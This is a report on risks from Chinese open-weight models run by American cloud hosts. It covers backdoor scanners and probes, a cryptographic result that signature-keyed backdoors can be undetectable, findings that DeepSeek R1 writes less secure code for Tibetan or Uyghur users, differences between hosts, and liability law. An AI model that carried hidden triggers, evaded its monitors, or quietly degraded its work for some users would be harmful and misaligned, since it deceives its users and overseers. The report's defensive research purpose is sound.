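The stronger label was right every time, so it would be worth acting on. The weaker one is nearly useless because it was applied to every clean model as well as one bad one, and no model got a clean result. A host that refused to list models with the weaker label would have rejected every clean model in the test. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, so he cautions that the figures don't predict how it would do on new ones.

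Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. A backdoor might respond to any prompt implying that the year is 2028, however the user phrases it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out this kind of trigger from the hidden behaviour it caused, which a host normally wouldn't know. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey this field and argue that a trigger is now better understood as a condition than as a fixed string. They also compared defences under the same test conditions and found that those designed for one stage of a model's training or release rarely worked against attacks from another. How well a defence worked also depended heavily on the model, so a detection rate measured on Llama may be a poor guide to how the same detector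 would perform on Kimi.

### Watching for the trigger in use

A host can also monitor the running model for signs that it has just received a trigger. The host doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance, because whoever wants to use the backdoor will supply it.

Several studies suggest that a model's internal activity reveals triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a host can't assume that turning one off would make the model safe.

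In earlier work on sleeper agents, simple detectors called probes could tell when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts their reported AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would rank a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. The same paper warns that a different kind of model, or one whose backdoor an attacker had trained to avoid a known probe, might not show the same signs.

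*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to adapters, small add-ons that change how a larger model behaves. The tool rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts across 75 backdoored adapters and made few mistakes on ordinary prompts. The method relies on the underlying model being trustworthy. It may suit a company that adds a stranger's adapter to a model it has good reason to trust, but it doesn't help a company worried about DeepSeek's own weights.

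A more unusual idea is to ask the model about its own hidden behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, trains a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. A host would have to retrain each model to do this, which would be expensive for a model the size of K3.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners will probably catch more backdoors, but two results proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) give reason to think that no scanner can catch them all.

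Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model and hide it from testers who can send the model inputs but can't look inside it. The backdoor uses a digital signature, the same kind of tool that software companies use to prove an update is genuine. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so anyone else would have to forge one to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

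In the second result, testers can't detect the backdoor even when they can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The result applies only to certain learning methods that use randomly generated features. The attacker follows the prescribed method with the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The researchers conclude that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The second result doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model trained in the usual way.

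Scanning can still catch some backdoors despite the theorem. The ones Microsoft's scanner caught came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which left traces. But the theorem does rule out a general promise that a model is free of backdoors, particularly from someone who has only tested it through an API. It leaves open whether a host could remove a backdoor without first detecting it, a question Goldwasser took up with other colleagues in 2025.

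### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

As with malware scans, even a good backdoor scanner can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, so this is only an illustration.)

Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore:

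90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

In a catalogue of 1,900 models, the host would have about 95 false alarms to investigate and probably two backdoored models, one of which the scanner might miss. A clean result is more useful. Of the 94,915 models that the scanner passes, ten have a backdoor, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. But the final risk is low mostly because the calculation assumes that backdoors were rare to begin with.

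For half of its alarms to be correct, the host would have to reduce its false alarm rate to about 0.09%. To show that it had done so, it would need to scan around 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and Microsoft's team had only 13 clean models. The host would also have to be sure that the models were clean, which is hard to establish because nobody has a perfect detector.

A false alarm is much quicker to rule out if the scanner provides evidence that people can check, rather than only a label like "suspicious". Microsoft's scanner reports the suspected trigger string. An engineer can add that string to a few prompts and see how the model responds, which may take minutes.

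### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek R1

The best-known evidence of hidden behaviour in a Chinese model came from an experiment rather than a scanner. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

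CrowdStrike tested the full R1 weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions telling the model who it was working for. One version might say that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which should make no difference to how the model's code stores a password. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

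Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee graded 85 of the answers by hand. Measured against those grades, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added details, and 27.2% of the time when told in its instructions that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed answers in every hundred, a relative increase of 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

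In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administration page, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club also had some flaws, but much less serious ones.

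The figure for Tibet could be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Across 121 versions, chance could produce three or four such gaps, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because chance alone wouldn't concentrate the gaps on the subjects that Chinese censors care about most.

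Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. In a similar effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others.

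The effect is also small, which fits an accident better than a plan. In five of the six insecure-code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, the trigger raised the share of flawed code from between 10% and 15% to around 90%. R1's share rose only from 19% to 27%. Someone who wanted to sabotage Tibetan control systems would presumably want a more reliable effect, although a weak one would be easier to deny.

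Whatever the cause, a Tibetan organisation's code may be less secure. Because the effect is in the weights, it could also appear on Azure or Bedrock, though CrowdStrike didn't test those services. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where people will use it, because a general benchmark wouldn't include the organisation's name or location.

### Has anyone found a deliberate backdoor?

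None of these studies shows a deliberate backdoor in a major model that Microsoft, Amazon or Google lists. The detection experiments used known backdoors that researchers had planted. CrowdStrike found a troubling pattern in R1 but no evidence of intent.

That is only weak evidence that the major models are free of hidden behaviour. None of the studies reports a scan of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, and a scan that found nothing could still have missed a trigger that depends on context. But Senator Cotton's warning that Chinese models may contain backdoors is equally hard to test, and in principle it applies to any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, including American ones.

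## The same model on different hosts

CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek R1's weights itself, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A customer on Azure or Bedrock instead uses a model through a service the host has set up, and that setup can change the model's answers. A safety result therefore applies to a particular deployment, meaning the weights plus the software and settings around them. It applies to another deployment only to the extent that the two are similar.

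### What a host can change

A host can store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. This saves memory and usually makes the model faster, but it rounds the weights. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, although groups of weights share a scaling factor that recovers some of the detail. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and their hosts, labels GLM-5.2 as 4-bit at Nebius and DeepInfra and 8-bit at GMI.

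Sometimes the developer, rather than the host, chooses low precision. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each, so Moonshot apparently released the model in compressed form. A host's precision should be compared with the precision the developer recommends, which may not be very high.

The chat template can also be wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 call tools as reliably on vLLM as on Moonshot's own service. It recommends only copies of the model with templates from after a particular update. A host that downloaded Kimi K2 before then and never refreshed its copy could have had an outdated template even though its weights were correct.

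Hosts use different serving programs too. AWS runs the six Chinese models it added in February 2026 on its own engine, Project Mantle, while many other hosts use vLLM or SGLang. A host can put a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before the customer's text and can also add a content filter. It also sets the context window, which is how much text the model can take in at once. Databricks offers K3 with a window of 205,000 tokens, while ten other services offer a million. A service that cuts the start of an overly long conversation could remove the customer's own safety instructions.

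The same model name can refer to different weights at different times. Artificial Analysis treats the April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro as superseded by version 0813. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the newer version is the official release and the older one was a preview. CAISI published its report on V4 Pro in May, so its results can't be about the version DeepSeek now recommends.

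### Accuracy across hosts

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was an early example of how much a model's performance can vary by host. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each of several hosts' copies. Willison (2025) called some of the differences surprising in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The blogger ndurner reported in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Bedrock's copy was about 10% behind the leading hosts' in that test, level with Google's. Bedrock's copy was also 6.3 percentage points behind on a set of difficult science questions, although its scores later improved.

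A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a regular index. It runs the official weights on its own machines, using the settings the developer recommends, and gives each host's service the same three tests:

- 500 tasks that require the model to call tools, run three times
- 250 hard academic questions, run ten times
- 25 questions about very long documents, run ten times

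That makes 4,250 test runs for each service. The index divides each score by the reference copy's score and averages the three results, so 100% means the service matched the reference.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts by November 2026, and its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 11, including Moonshot itself. The table shows some of the scores.

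| Host | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 99% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | 78% | Not listed |
| Together AI | 81% | 101% |
| Baseten | 100% | 98% |
| Fireworks | Not listed | 97% |
| Moonshot | Not listed | 100% |

All 11 services offering K3 scored between 95% and 101%, so hosts can closely reproduce even a very large model. Together AI reproduced K3 closely but not gpt-oss-120b, so a buyer can't assume that a host accurate for one model will be accurate for another. Comparisons can also become misleading quickly, as Bedrock's improvement since 2025 shows.

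The average can hide a serious fault in one area. On the tool test for gpt-oss-120b, some services scored 22%, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. A service with that score would still get an index of about 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests.

Artificial Analysis traces many of the gaps to ordinary settings. Some hosts cut GLM-5.2 off before it had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. The gaps for gpt-oss-120b came partly from differences in how hosts parsed its tool calls, and the model reasoned much less on some hosts at the same nominal setting. Most hosts matched the reference score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

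None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The same settings could affect refusals, though, and a fault might improve a safety score. If a host cuts an answer off before the dangerous part, a grader may count the answer as harmless, and the same model would get a worse safety score on a host that let it finish.

### Moonshot's checks of other hosts

Moonshot has reason to care how other companies run Kimi, because users who get poor answers may blame the model. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot has already run through its own API. It then compares the host's responses with Moonshot's, checking when the model calls a tool and what it puts in the call, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a version of the verifier.

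Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports a test on 15 November 2025 in which Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard API and 1,984 on its faster one, a difference of about 1%. On Fireworks, the model made 1,703, or 13% fewer than on the standard API. Every call on all three services had the correct format, so checking only for broken calls would have missed the lower count on Fireworks. Fireworks now runs K3 for Microsoft's customers, but these figures are for an older model and shouldn't be applied to K3.

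Moonshot expanded the tool when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since K2 Thinking came out. Many of these scores came from the wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Moonshot made its own API enforce the right values. It then tested various hosts and found that differences from its own service were "widespread".

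The newer version first checks that a host enforces the required settings. It then tests image reading, tool calls and long mathematical answers, which can expose caching bugs and quantization damage that short answers don't. The final test, on coding, isn't public. Moonshot says the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A host can afford that, but most customers wouldn't want to pay for it after every update.

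Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models for testing, which could explain how Microsoft listed K3.1 Pro a day after the promised release of its weights. However, Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own API as the standard. Artificial Analysis is more independent, and its K3 results suggest that the large differences Moonshot found aren't inevitable.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

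A customer may suspect that a host has quietly substituted a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for this that needs only answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore compares the distribution of answers from each source.

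Suppose a tester asks each copy to name a colour ten times. The reference copy answers "red" eight times and "blue" twice, while the service answers "red" four times and "blue" six times. The tester calculates how often pairs of answers match:

- Among the reference answers, 29 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.64.
- Among the service's answers, 21 of the 45 pairs match, or 0.47.
- Between the two groups, 44 of the 100 pairs match, or 0.44.

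The measure of difference, a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

difference = match rate within the reference + match rate within the service − 2 × match rate between them

Here it is 0.64 + 0.47 − 0.88, or 0.23. For longer answers, one version of the test counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

To find out whether the 0.23 difference could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly mixes all 20 answers together, divides them randomly into two groups of ten and recalculates the difference. If the two copies behave alike, the labels "reference" and "service" don't matter, so the shuffled groups show what differences chance can produce. In this example, about 17% of shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, which is too many to conclude that the host's copy behaves differently. With 50 answers from each copy in the same proportions, fewer than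 one in 1,000 shuffles would give a difference that large.

Real tests use many prompts, which lets small differences add up. With an average of ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% across various kinds of tampering. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers than Meta's weights did. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of those.

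The 11 hosts didn't necessarily cheat. A host might have quantized or fine-tuned the model, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the answers got worse.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much less reliable for quantization. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually near 5%, roughly what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag by chance. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model, even with a reputable host, because their serving software worked differently. The test can therefore miss a quantized model or flag an honest host, so it is better suited to detecting a major model substitution than to settling a dispute about precision.

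### Lower precision and refusals

Rounding a model's weights changes the score it gives each possible next token. Usually this makes little difference. But when a model is only just inclined to refuse a request, the scores for starting with "Sorry" and "Sure" may be almost equal, and a small change can affect which one it picks. The rest of the answer tends to follow from that word, so rounding could make a model refuse more or less often.

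Rager, Wendler and colleagues found that compressing a smaller version of R1 1776 to lower precision brought back some of the political answers that Perplexity had trained out. Compression can therefore partly undo a change made to a model after its original training. Most models also get their safety training late, so compression might weaken that too, but a result about political answers can't show how often a compressed model would help write ransomware.

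ndurner also tested the security of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, and found that results from different deployments sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more. A gap that size could change a buyer's decision. Deployments differ in more than precision, though, so the gap can't be put down to rounding alone.

The statistical test can hardly distinguish a compressed model from the original, so their ordinary answers are probably similar. But safety failures are rare answers to unusual prompts, and a test of ordinary answers provides little evidence about them. A host that compresses a model should run its safety tests on the compressed version.

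### Booz Allen's study of Chinese coding models

In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it announced the results on 5 June. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) concluded that Chinese models write less secure code when they appear to be working for the US government, and recommended banning them from government and critical infrastructure. The results could depend heavily on how the models were deployed, which nobody has described.

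The design is close to CrowdStrike's. The researchers gave each model a coding task, such as building an administration page for a company's staff, and changed one line in its instructions to say, for example, that the code was for a US federal agency, a bank or a football fan site. They then scored the code for security flaws. With the federal agency in the instructions, Qwen3-Coder's score for flaws rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

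Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but refusals left only 1,016 to score. Split evenly across five models and 27 versions of the instructions, that would be fewer than eight runs per combination, although the researchers repeated important tests up to 15 times. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be due to chance. Booz Allen also claims in the appendix that every Chinese model refused every task aimed at China, but a chart in the same appendix shows DeepSeek refusing only 8% of them.

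The report lists "cloud API vs. locally hosted" among the things the researchers varied, but a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and hadn't run them locally. Neither the report nor the appendix names a host, so a reader can't tell whether "Qwen3-Coder" means Alibaba's own service or an American-hosted copy, or at what precision the model ran.

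Booz Allen says the largest risks probably come from the weights and the rules that guide a model's answers. This is plausible because CrowdStrike found a similar effect when it ran R1's weights directly. CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning, and no host's filter could have caused that.

But some of Booz Allen's results could come from the services. In one case, MiniMax's reasoning quoted a rule against military work as part of "my instructions". Booz Allen treats this as a rule learned in training, and models can recite such rules, but a hidden system prompt added by the service would look much the same. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that Chinese models may show more bias when people use them online.

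A host that runs Qwen at low precision or with a bad template might make all of its code worse, which would distort the comparison with Claude. These faults would be less likely to make the code worse only when the instructions mention a federal agency. That would require the host to treat the two prompts differently, for instance through a hidden instruction about foreign governments, so the weights are the more likely cause of the 130% increase, if it is real. The researchers could check by sending the same prompts to a downloaded copy and to two named hosts.

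Even if the flaws come from the weights, they may not be deliberate, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that they are. Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers, and suspected they were a side effect of political training. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said Booz Allen hadn't published enough evidence to support its claims about the cause. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and technology services to the government, so it stands to gain from demand for more testing.

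### What a customer can ask for

A customer who wants to rely on a published test should first ask the host to pin the version, so that the model changes only when the customer agrees. NVIDIA's DeepSeek listing has the number 0813 in its name, but Microsoft's is just "DeepSeek-V4-Pro", so a customer should ask Microsoft which release it hosts and how much notice it gives before replacing the model.

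If a host published a hash, or checksum, of a model's weights, customers could compare it with the hash of the developer's files. It should also cover the template and configuration files, since an outdated template contributed to the problems with Kimi K2. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to publish one for the Chinese models it offers serverlessly. Even if they did, customers couldn't inspect the host's machines to confirm that those files were running. A hash in a contract would still be useful because it would identify the promised model more precisely than a product name does.

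Hosts could also disclose their settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* shows that this takes little space. For each reference copy, it lists the source of the weights, the precision, the serving program's version and the main launch settings. Some GLM-5.2 services label their precision, which is a start. Customers should also ask about any hidden system prompt and limits on answer length.

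Customers who use managed compute can calculate the hash of the model files themselves and decide when to update. With Bedrock's Custom Model Import, AWS still runs the serving software, so a matching hash would show that the files are the same but not that they are served the same way.

Customers need to repeat their tests after an update. Artificial Analysis refreshes its results periodically and will rerun its tests if a host asks, but it describes the results as snapshots and doesn't test refusals. Customers' own tests have to be large enough to detect a change. If the share of unacceptable answers rose from 5% before an update to 10% after it, a customer using separate sets of prompts would need about 430 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With only 50 in each set, the number of unacceptable answers would be expected to rise from two or three to five, which could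 easily be due to chance.

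## Who answers for a hosted model

A customer can pin a model's version, repeat the tests after every update, and still lose money because of something the model wrote, such as a script that deletes the customer's order records. In this example, the developer gave the weights away, the host ran them as agreed, and the customer's own staff let the script run. Who pays depends mostly on contracts. Governments are also deciding whether hosts should carry more of the risk, and whether hosts should be allowed to offer some models at all.

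### What the contracts leave with the customer

The company is unlikely to recover anything from the developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That licence provides the model "as is", with no warranty, and excludes liability for damage.

The host promises more, but mainly about its own service. For models it sells directly, Microsoft offers support and service level agreements, which are commitments on matters such as availability. Support for partner models comes from the companies that supply them. Neither promise covers a bad script. Customers must make sure that their use of any model complies with the law and with Microsoft's acceptable use policy. Just Security points out that Microsoft's documentation also leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models Microsoft doesn't sell directly.

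Microsoft classes every catalogue model from another company as a "Non-Microsoft Product", subject to the terms that come with the model. A customer with a complaint about the weights must therefore rely on the developer's licence, which may offer no remedy.

It is less clear which terms cover the models Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft says it sells them under its own Product Terms. Later on the same page, it says customers pay for these models through Azure's meters, but that the models "aren't subject to Azure service terms". Someone buying the "Direct from Azure" version of DeepSeek V4 Pro should ask Microsoft in writing which terms apply if something goes wrong.

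Amazon and Google both offer an indemnity, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what a model writes. In 2025, each company's list of covered services contained only its own products, such as Amazon's Nova models and Google's Gemini. An open model from DeepSeek or Moonshot came with its developer's licence instead. Both companies' general cloud terms also disclaim most warranties. A buyer who wants an indemnity for a Chinese model can check whether the current list names it.

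Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, so there may be a further contract that the customer never sees. Customers can't tell what happens to their service if that agreement ends.

### When a host becomes a "provider" in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free. It must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

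In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a developer that uploads its model to a public site as the model's provider. A host doesn't become the provider just by running the weights, so DeepSeek would remain the provider of V4 Pro when Microsoft runs it in Sweden.

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold:

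computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

Hosts will rarely come close to the threshold. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Microsoft used about 460,000 examples to turn R1 into MAI-DS-R1. If those examples averaged 2,000 tokens (a guess), Microsoft trained on 0.92 billion tokens, or about 0.006% of the original amount. Each token takes roughly the same computing in both cases, so Microsoft would have used less than 1/5,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Yet the retraining changed which questions the model answers and how often it produces harmful content, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

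A company that builds a model into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, becomes the provider of that AI system. The developer usually remains the provider of the model itself. But if the developer has clearly excluded the European market, then under the guidelines, the company that brings the product to Europe also counts as the model's provider. It would then have to provide a summary of training data it has probably never seen.

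Developers outside Europe have the same duties and must normally appoint a representative in the EU. An open licence exempts them from that requirement and from much of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open if it requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so K3's licence probably doesn't qualify.

The Act lets the Commission fine a provider, but the Commission would struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no assets in Europe. The host is much easier to reach, but it doesn't have the provider's duties under the Act.

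### The American plans of 2025

In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four measures that officials had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
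- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect supply chains.
- The White House considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped all four. The liability condition appears in Axios' original reporting, which attributes it to one unnamed source close to the administration. Under the order, a cautious host would probably have dropped the models, because nobody can guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger.

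Adding a developer to the Entity List seems unlikely to keep Americans from using weights that anyone can download, although Axios says it would "effectively cut off" American access to the developer's technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, and AWS still added two of its GLM models to Bedrock 13 months later. A listing could make it harder for a host to send the developer technical help, but it doesn't forbid using what the developer has already published.

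### From Kimi K3 to the August framework

K3's launch on 16 July 2026 revived the debate. About a week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. The officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5.

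Moonshot denied distilling Fable 5 to train K3, and the dates give the denial some support. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher model. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

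The accusation could affect whether K3 stays available, though it doesn't show whether K3 is safe to use. Full sanctions generally stop American companies from paying the target. If Amazon shares revenue with Moonshot, as Yicai reported, sanctions could threaten the Bedrock listing.

On 27 July, 179 companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict open models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. Google and Amazon sell access to Chinese models, which gave them a commercial interest in signing. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. The newspaper also reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban.

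The White House's August framework did not settle who answers for a hosted model. It lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

### The DeepSeek order and other rules in force

The clearest American rule applies only to government work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS issued it on 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

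Many federal contractors must now ask whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in their work for a civilian agency, and report any use within three business days of finding it. This requirement appears to cover a contractor that uses DeepSeek through Bedrock to write code for such an agency, as well as one that uses Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 to do so.

Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from the issue date, that period ended in September, about a month before the order became public, though agencies may have received the order earlier.

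Much of DHS's published reasoning concerns DeepSeek's own service, including servers in China, personal data that users give when they sign up, and flaws in the iPhone app. None of these affects a copy of the weights on an American host. DHS may have other evidence, or may have wanted a rule that agencies could apply without investigating how each product runs DeepSeek.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have separate orders, which define the banned products more narrowly and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The 2026 defence act had already banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon, as Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) notes.

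Federal buyers can also demand information that private customers struggle to get. Under a White House budget office memo, agencies may require a seller that didn't develop a model to disclose its filters, system prompts and fine-tuning, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memo carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", so its main concern is political neutrality, but these disclosures would still help show whether a host had changed a model's answers.

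Two US measures from November 2026 restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power and chips, but neither stops Microsoft or Amazon from running Qwen. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an export rule that limits how much computing power foreign data centres can sell to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department also put Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. This restricts Apex's purchases of AI chips.

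### Proposals from Congress and the White House

In April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report came out on 20 November with 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the lawmakers want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

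The inquiry may already have changed Cursor's plans. The company had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three unnamed people cited by Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Congress was also considering the 2027 defence bill, and by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

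| Measure | Status at the end of November 2026 | Effect on a private customer of a hosted Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek orders for federal agencies | In force | None, unless the customer does federal work |
| Disclosure by sellers of language models | In force for federal purchases | None directly |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips | In force | None directly |
| White House framework | Voluntary and unpublished | None for released open models |
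| Ban in federal work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by House committees | Could affect contractors and infrastructure operators |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion, according to Reuters | Would have to name the model publicly |
| Bans on specific models | Reported White House preference | Could lose access through American hosts |
| Liability for hosts | Dropped in 2025, according to Axios | None |

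No rule in force stops an American host from selling a Chinese model to a private company, but the rules may still discourage it. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) predicts that technology companies that want government work will avoid DeepSeek's models for any purpose, because banning a model throughout a company is simpler than proving that nobody used it on a federal contract.

### China may restrict the supply first

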